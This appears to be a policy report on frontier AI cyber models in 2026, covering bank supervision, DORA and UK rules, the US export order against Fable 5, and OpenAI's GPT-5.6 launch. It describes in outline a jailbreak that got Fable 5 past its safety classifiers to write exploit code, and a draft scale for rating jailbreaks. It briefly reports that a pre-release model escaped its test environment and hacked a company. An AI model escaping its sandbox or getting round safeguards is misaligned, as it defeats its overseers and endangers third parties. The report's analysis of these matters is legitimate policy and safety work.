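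The officials published nothing about what they said. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article by a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that this leaves the banks in a difficult position, because a bank that is later attacked will have no record of what the officials warned it about or expected it to do. The article proposes that the agencies send each bank a confidential written summary, which the board's risk committee would have to consider. Agencies have reasons to prefer informal talks, since documents can surface in lawsuits and limit what supervisors do later. But the banks' lawyers will interpret the warning anyway, and supervisors cannot correct any mistakes without seeing that interpretation.

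By May, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also had Mythos, and Dimon said he thought hundreds of people at JPMorganChase were working on the problem full time. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. The pause gave the banks time to deal with the weaknesses the model was exposing. People familiar with the decision said examiners were still in touch with the banks and oversight had not decreased. Still, some of the largest banks were getting used to an unreleased model while their supervisors postponed some formal inspections of their security.

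### Supervisors and foreign banks without access

The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos by May. The Federal Reserve, which had helped raise the alarm, still had no access three months after the meeting, according to CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that "we are not the deciders as to who has access" and that he was asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions.

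A supervisor without the model can still ask a bank who approved its use, what problems the scan revealed and how quickly staff fixed them, but it cannot repeat the scan to see what the bank missed. The Fed could not use Mythos to check its own payment systems either.

In Britain, the central bank and most of the banks it supervises were in the same position. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared" for frontier AI. British banks still could not test their systems with Mythos in May, so the group's confidence cannot have come from such tests. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews'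 *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic planned to extend access to banks in Europe and the UK, according to a Reuters report relayed by Retail Banker International. By mid-July only a few banks in Britain had the model, mainly local branches of US banks, and the large domestic banks had no timetable for getting it, according to CFi.CN's *英国银行无缘顶级AI安全模型Mythos 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026). A London branch of an American bank could search for flaws using a tool its British competitors lacked, although both answered to some of the same regulators.

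The Bank of England's first AI tests concerned a different danger, "herding", in which many AI systems sell at once and make a market fall worse (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). By July the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber stress tests. The governor wrote to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that these tests would probably have to put more weight on attacks that disrupt several firms at once or spread through shared suppliers (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). The Bank was also considering whether the most important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines, or switch to a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

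### What international bodies said about unequal access

Bailey told the committee that some restriction on access to Mythos was an important part of managing the risk, but that attacks would cross borders and countries therefore needed to cooperate. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries. City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* reported that Anthropic would brief the board's members on weaknesses the model had found. In August he urged G20 governments to support safe and responsible release of models "on a global basis", according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). That summary does not specify which banks should get a model first or who should decide.

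Four economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argue in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) that frontier AI's effect on systemic risk depends on who gets the best tools, who can pay for the computing power, and what attackers and defenders each stand to gain. They want defenders to have frontier models before attackers do, and suggest that authorities encourage operators of systemically important infrastructure to take part in testing before release. They reason that banks, left alone, will probably search too little for flaws in widely used software, because a bank that finds one pays for the whole search but shares the benefit with every other user.

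This is a reason to give access to the institutions whose discoveries would help the most other users, even if they are not the biggest customers, and to share results with institutions that have no access. Restricting one model does not protect institutions without access from attacks using cheaper models. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with models such as DeepSeek, though they do not show that the cheaper models would succeed as often. Hackers also may not need the restricted model. CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding tool, in an attack on South Korean banks.

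Supervisors have since focused on things they can check without access. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

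### US rules: a gap in the guidance

Federal guidance on model risk does not cover US banks' use of generative or agentic AI. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. Regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, ten days after the meeting at the Treasury. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new text leaves out these kinds of AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as credit scores. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The agencies promised to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI.

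A bank can therefore have extensive documentation on the model that estimates its mortgage losses while no federal model guidance covers the AI that searches its payment code. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that regulators can still act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, including those resulting from poor management of models. Stanley's (2026) opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to manage the risks of AI when regulators have not told them how.

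But regulators were also proposing to narrow that remaining power. Under a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed in October 2025, an examiner could act on a security weakness only if it was "likely" to cause material financial harm to the bank, not if harm was merely possible. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees banking, objected in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted on 3 June. She wrote that a flaw nobody has exploited may be hard to classify as likely to cause harm. Warren opposes the administration's bank deregulation in general, but her point applies directly to Mythos, which can report hundreds of serious flaws to a bank with no evidence that attackers know about any of them.

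The more useful US text is the guidance on outside suppliers that the federal banking agencies issued in June 2023. It covers the whole supplier relationship, from planning, background checks and contract terms to monitoring and termination, and a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. In May 2026 four industry groups proposed reforms to how examiners apply the guidance (Consumer Bankers Association, *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable*, 2026). One proposal is for regulators to accommodate the practical limits banks face with dominant cloud and AI providers (American Fintech Council, 2026). The banks' complaint is fair, because a small bank cannot make a leading AI developer open its records. But if an examiner accepts less evidence for that reason, the bank still does not know whether the supplier is safe.

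State regulators have been more specific. In September, their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. At the federal level, Harker (2026) argued the same month in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had usable tools, even though federal guidance had stopped short of rules.

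### EU, UK and Australian rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, test its systems, control changes to its software and report major incidents. Stricter duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or its ability to operate. The contract must then let the firm and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have an exit plan. DORA does not distinguish between released and unreleased products, so a developer that refuses audits should not be able to supply such a service to an EU bank.

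The UK's critical third parties regime puts duties on suppliers. The Treasury can designate companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then set requirements for them and demand information. MPs complained in April that the Treasury would not commit to designating major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026. On 9 July Bailey expected designations within days. A developer whose model a few banks are trying out would probably not qualify, because the financial system could survive its failure. The regime is therefore more likely to cover the cloud provider hosting an unreleased model than the model's developer.

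British banks have to manage suppliers below that threshold themselves. On 15 May the UK's conduct regulator, the FCA, issued a statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. It calls for boards that understand the risk, faster repair of flaws, control over suppliers and open-source software, and quick recovery. The three bodies say it adds no new expectations, and it is mostly about defending against frontier AI. It gives little guidance on what a bank should ask before using an unreleased model itself.

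Utilities fall under different laws. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors, including energy, water and healthcare. It requires operators to register assets and report cyber incidents. Many must keep a written programme for managing risks from cyberattacks, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. The law is technology-neutral, so a water company that gives an AI developer access to its code would have to treat the developer as a supplier risk, whether or not the model is on sale.

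A written programme covers only the systems that managers know about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, staff were using public AI tools without approval, including some administrators with high-level access to systems. One interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people were doing so. The interviewees reported no major incident, but an operator that cannot see its staff using a public chatbot may also struggle to limit an unreleased model to the few people with permission.

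US hospitals also have privacy duties under federal health privacy law, which requires them to have a contract with any supplier that handles patient data on their behalf. That would include an AI developer if its model processed patient records. Hospitals also depend heavily on other companies' software in medical devices and records systems, so early access would often reveal flaws that only a supplier can fix. The June executive order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the small operators that should get government help with AI-based defence, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*.

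### Scanning code and operating a live system

An institution can use the same model in two very different ways. It can give the model a copy of its code and ask it to find flaws, or it can let the model act on the systems that serve its customers, for example by blocking payments or changing network settings during an attack.

| | Scanning a copy of the code | Operating a live system |
|---|---|---|
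| A typical mistake | A false alarm or a missed flaw | A blocked salary payment or a shut-off server |
| Who can catch it | Engineers, before anything changes | Often nobody until customers notice |
| What the developer may see | Source code | Code, network activity and customer data |
| If access ends | The search stops and payments continue | The bank needs a working substitute at once |
| Likely status under DORA | Open to argument | Critical or important |

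Nearly all the published evidence is about scanning software for flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the Firefox browser's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, and Mosk's study of early access counted software flaws. The accounts from JPMorganChase and other large banks describe teams testing code and repairing weaknesses. Anthropic's anecdote about a partner bank that stopped a fraudulent transfer with the model's help comes closest to an exception, but it does not establish that the model could act on payments by itself. In Australia, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no case of unapproved AI acting as an agent or running anything critical to safety.

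Some institutions may let a frontier model act on live systems. US regulators are asking about AI agents in cyber defence, which suggests they don't consider the idea remote. The British statement in May also told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences, because people may be too slow to stop an automated attack. This is a good reason to give AI some authority in an emergency. But a model's skill at finding flaws is weak evidence that it will block the right payment, so a bank that moves from scanning to live operation needs separate tests and approval.

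### A bank scans its payment software

Suppose a large US bank with a subsidiary in Frankfurt gets an unreleased model and wants to use it on the software that moves customers' money. The bank copies the code into a test environment with no connection to real accounts.

Before the scan, the bank should record why it needs this model, who approved it, which code it is sending, who at the bank can use the model, and how long the developer keeps the material (30 days by default for Mythos). It should also plan how to carry on without the model. In the United States, most of this follows from the supplier guidance. The Frankfurt subsidiary also has to enter the contract in its DORA register and decide whether the service supports a critical function. The bank could reasonably decide that it does not, because payments would continue if the scan stopped. It should record its reasons, because that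 decision also lets it avoid a hard negotiation over audits.

The bank probably cannot examine how the developer trained the model or confirm who else can log in. It may not know when the model changes, since Anthropic kept the name Mythos Preview for a noticeably stronger version. Glasswing's contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any bank obtained a right to audit.

When the model reports a flaw, the bank's engineers can and should try to reproduce it and judge how serious it is, because Claude's severity ratings have often been too high. They have no such check when the model reports that code is clean. The bank could plant known flaws in a copy of the code and count how many the model finds, but that would only partly show how well it finds unknown ones. The bank should therefore keep its ordinary security tests, even if the model finds more flaws than they do.

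If the model finds a serious flaw in the bank's own code, staff should first search their records for signs that someone has already exploited it. US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*), but a flaw that nobody has exploited is not a breach. DORA also requires reports of major incidents but makes reports of significant threats voluntary. A bank can therefore hold a list of dangerous flaws in its payment system without having to report any of them as an incident.

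The bank then has to repair the flaw without breaking anything. Bailey warned that a much larger number of fixes could itself cause errors and outages, even without an attacker. Engineers should test each fix, including any that the model wrote, and keep a way to reverse it. If a bad fix stops payments for a day, the bank may have to report the outage as an incident.

A flaw in a supplier's product is harder to deal with because the bank cannot repair it. The bank should report it privately to the supplier, with enough detail to reproduce it. In the meantime, it can switch off the affected feature, restrict connections to it and watch for attacks. Other banks probably have the same flaw. Warren's letter quotes a Federal Reserve staff study which found that nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and security services. Publishing the flaw before a fix exists would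 help attackers, but waiting for the supplier leaves the other banks unaware of it.

Anthropic loosened Glasswing's confidentiality terms in May, so the bank could warn other banks and its regulators. The incident rules do not require it to, however, because they apply to breaches rather than flaws. A bank might also hesitate to give a regulator a list of unrepaired flaws. US regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own data, but Pape notes that the memo containing this promise is unenforceable.

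### When access ends

The developer might withdraw the model before this work is finished, or a government might order it to. In June 2026, Anthropic had to disable Mythos 5 for every user, and access returned in stages. A bank that uses the model only to scan code could still process payments, but it would have possible flaws that nobody had confirmed and fixes it could no longer test with the model that suggested them. Attackers who had found the same flaws with another tool could still exploit them.

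The bank can prepare for this at little cost. It should store every finding on its own systems, with the steps to reproduce it, and confirm the most serious flaws first. It should also try a second model before it needs one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out weeks after Mythos Preview, did slightly better on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tests. But a second American model would not help much if the US government restricted both, so a bank outside the United States has more reason to keep conventional tools and staff who can use them.

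Losing a model that operates live systems would be much more serious. If it were screening payments for attacks, the bank would have to choose within minutes between letting payments through unscreened and stopping them. It should make this decision in advance and rehearse running without the model, as DORA's exit plans and the British rules on recovery imply. The bank and its supplier should also agree in the contract on who bears the burden if a government review delays a model, as TechTarget advises. Such a clause can settle a dispute over costs, but it cannot keep the model running after a government orders the developer to switch it off.

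## The US restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers because the administration had asked it to limit the release. By 9 July the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but the government had not published the standard it applied to either, and its legal power to issue the June order was still in doubt.

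| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its order; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the June order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
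| 7 July | OpenAI announces a public launch after government tests |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, has fewer safeguards.

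Security requests are hard to filter because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts them into four groups. Fable 5 should never help with ransomware or with sabotaging a power plant. It should also refuse to write exploits or run penetration tests, which security professionals do every day, because Anthropic cannot yet tell reliably who is asking. It may look for flaws that other tools can already find, although the classifiers block many of these requests as a precaution. Requests for ordinary debugging and patching should go through. Anthropic made this precautionary "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that users would find it frustrating.

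A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a specific task. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks can get past every safeguard in the industry, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying the government had also approved the deployment.

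### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the launch. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

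The administration may have wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that it used export controls because they were available. The article cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it may collect users' citizenship. This might let the company obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

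Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. His reason differed from the one that dominated the public argument. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics about the danger. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak.

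### What Amazon found

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon was well placed to get the government's attention because it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and was a Glasswing launch partner. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

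In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the administration's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the model's safeguards could fail. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after it refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, anyone with a subscription could have had abilities that Anthropic had in April considered too dangerous for general release. An official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

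Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but anybody with the Amazon report could repeat them on public models.

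Anthropic's account changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It still called the work routine and defensive, although its own list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development. The safeguards had therefore failed at something they were meant to do, even if the failure did little harm.

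Most security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. On 14 June a group of cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* counted more than a hundred signatories, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Google. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome because their employers used Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the shutdown.

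### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the shutdown, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts |
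| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

The combined score places a jailbreak on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the score understates the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

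Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, because the draft assumes no other tool could find it at the time. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would probably also rate CJS-0, so the proposed scale would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible because the aim is to estimate how much harm it could add. But the result depends heavily on who picks the tools and runs the comparison, and a government has good reason not to leave that to the developer.

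*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, assess reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and rate it on similar criteria. The government's response could then range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. In June, the government went straight from an informal request to an order that took the model away from everyone.

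### How access came back

Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. An annex named the organisations, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were included, among them large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

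About 200 firms had been able to use Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), so many of them were still waiting. Semafor reported that the administration had also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern was unrelated to Amazon's jailbreak, and an improved classifier would not have resolved it.

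Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, therefore came back first, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed off. This had some logic, since the government could name every organisation using Mythos 5 but knew little about the millions of people who might use Fable 5. But the order had also taken a model for coding and research away from the public because of a dispute about hacking.

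Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, the case for the June order looks weaker. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published on the day the company got its models back.

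On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments on which he relied:

- Anthropic will look for security risks and report them to the government.
- It will work with the government on how to release these models and future ones.
- It will disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

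Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would provide staff to help with the tests and computing power for joint research. Anthropic calls the shared industry standard it hopes to develop "voluntary", but the commitments in Lutnick's letter are less voluntary because breaking them could bring back the licence requirement.

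Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited. With the order lifted, Commerce no longer required a licence for any user, but the government still influenced which organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. On 9 July, Quartz (2026) still described Mythos 5 as restricted to a narrow set of American organisations.

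### Is using a model an export?

Export controls mostly cover things that leave the country, such as chips and machine tools, but they also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to an engineer from India, US law may treat this as an export to India. The June order extended this idea to AI by, in effect, treating a foreign national's use of Fable 5 as an export of the model, even if that person was in San Francisco.

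The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. An order covering all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented.

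The letter cited two powers. The first concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first an odd choice, because Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

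Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the things Commerce might be trying to control. The model's weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards. Commerce could also target dangerous answers, on the theory that they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools that export law already covers. That theory would justify blocking all use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

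The order actually targeted any use of the model, which is where its legal basis is weakest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover such use.

*Harvard Law Review*'s essay examines in more detail the word "release", on which the deemed export rule depends. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. If using Fable 5 is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict its use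 by foreign nationals inside the United States.

Commerce's best reply may be that a rival might eventually acquire the technology through distillation, which means training its own system on a model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay compares distillation with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code even though such recovery is possible, if difficult. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not decisive, because distillation may transfer more of what makes a product valuable.

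Other legal routes had problems too. Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The Treasury can use sanctions to restrict some cloud services, as it has done with Russia, but the law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

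Rozenshtein is less critical of the government than the essay is. Writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, he called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". But both regard the order as a stretch, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with standards and a defined process. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

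On 18 June four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asks what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. Kessler later told the House that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one.

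A court might have settled some of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, relying partly on the protection for informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left no ban for a judge to lift. The theory that using a model can be an export could still be used in a later dispute.

### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

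OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available. Sol is the most capable of the three models in the series. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates it below "Critical", the threshold for the most dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI notes that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

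OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as many tokens. OpenAI was therefore preparing to sell everyone a model that performed about as well on this test as the one Anthropic had held back in April. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relied on safeguards, including classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

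On 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, reporting that only customers the administration had approved could use Sol, and Wingrove and Metz also described the partners as approved. Techopedia, citing The Information, says an internal OpenAI memo described approval customer by customer. Techopedia also says Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

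If officials could remove names from OpenAI's list, they shared the decision about who got access, whereas if they only received a copy, OpenAI made that decision alone. OpenAI's sentence is accurate in both cases, so it does not contradict the press reports. The memo is the best evidence that officials had a veto, but neither OpenAI nor the government has publicly confirmed it. Outsiders could not ask the customers because OpenAI had not named them.

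The same disagreement returned on 7 July, when a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quoted a White House official, who objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that companies decide when to release their models. The official pointed to the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve.

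The White House statement may be legally accurate, since nobody has published an order requiring OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down its main competitor's best models. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A request backed by that power is hard to refuse. It is also harder to challenge than the order to Anthropic, which gave Congress a document to question and Legion something to sue over.

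Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake. If the government bought one, it would have a financial interest in OpenAI while reviewing releases from both OpenAI and its rivals.

### Objections from the industry and from Sacks

OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers, security teams and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest path to a broad release while the government worked out a repeatable process. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding, without any law, process or oversight, company by company who got the newest models.

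Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, now warned against going further. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes him as writing that the United States had set out to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." His two positions are compatible, since one can support withdrawing a product after a reported failure and still oppose delaying every new model. But they show how little even the president's allies agreed on the purpose of the restrictions.

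Sacks's argument depends partly on how close Chinese models are to American ones. Axios cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If they have, a delay would give American defenders no advantage, and American companies might lose customers. But China's GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If that gap is real, holding back American models for a few weeks could still deny attackers capabilities they cannot get elsewhere.

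Other countries worried about their dependence on US models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the cut-off showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight and will encourage them to build their own. It also warns that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate separately with Washington. The events of June support this, since Anthropic negotiated to end a legal order and accepted conditions on its future models, while OpenAI negotiated the terms of an informal request.

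Government testing before the launch did not prevent every problem. Later in July, an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified the model that had escaped its test environment as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The published accounts of the June review focus on what people might do with the model and leave unclear whether CAISI also tested what it might do by itself.

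### Daybreak

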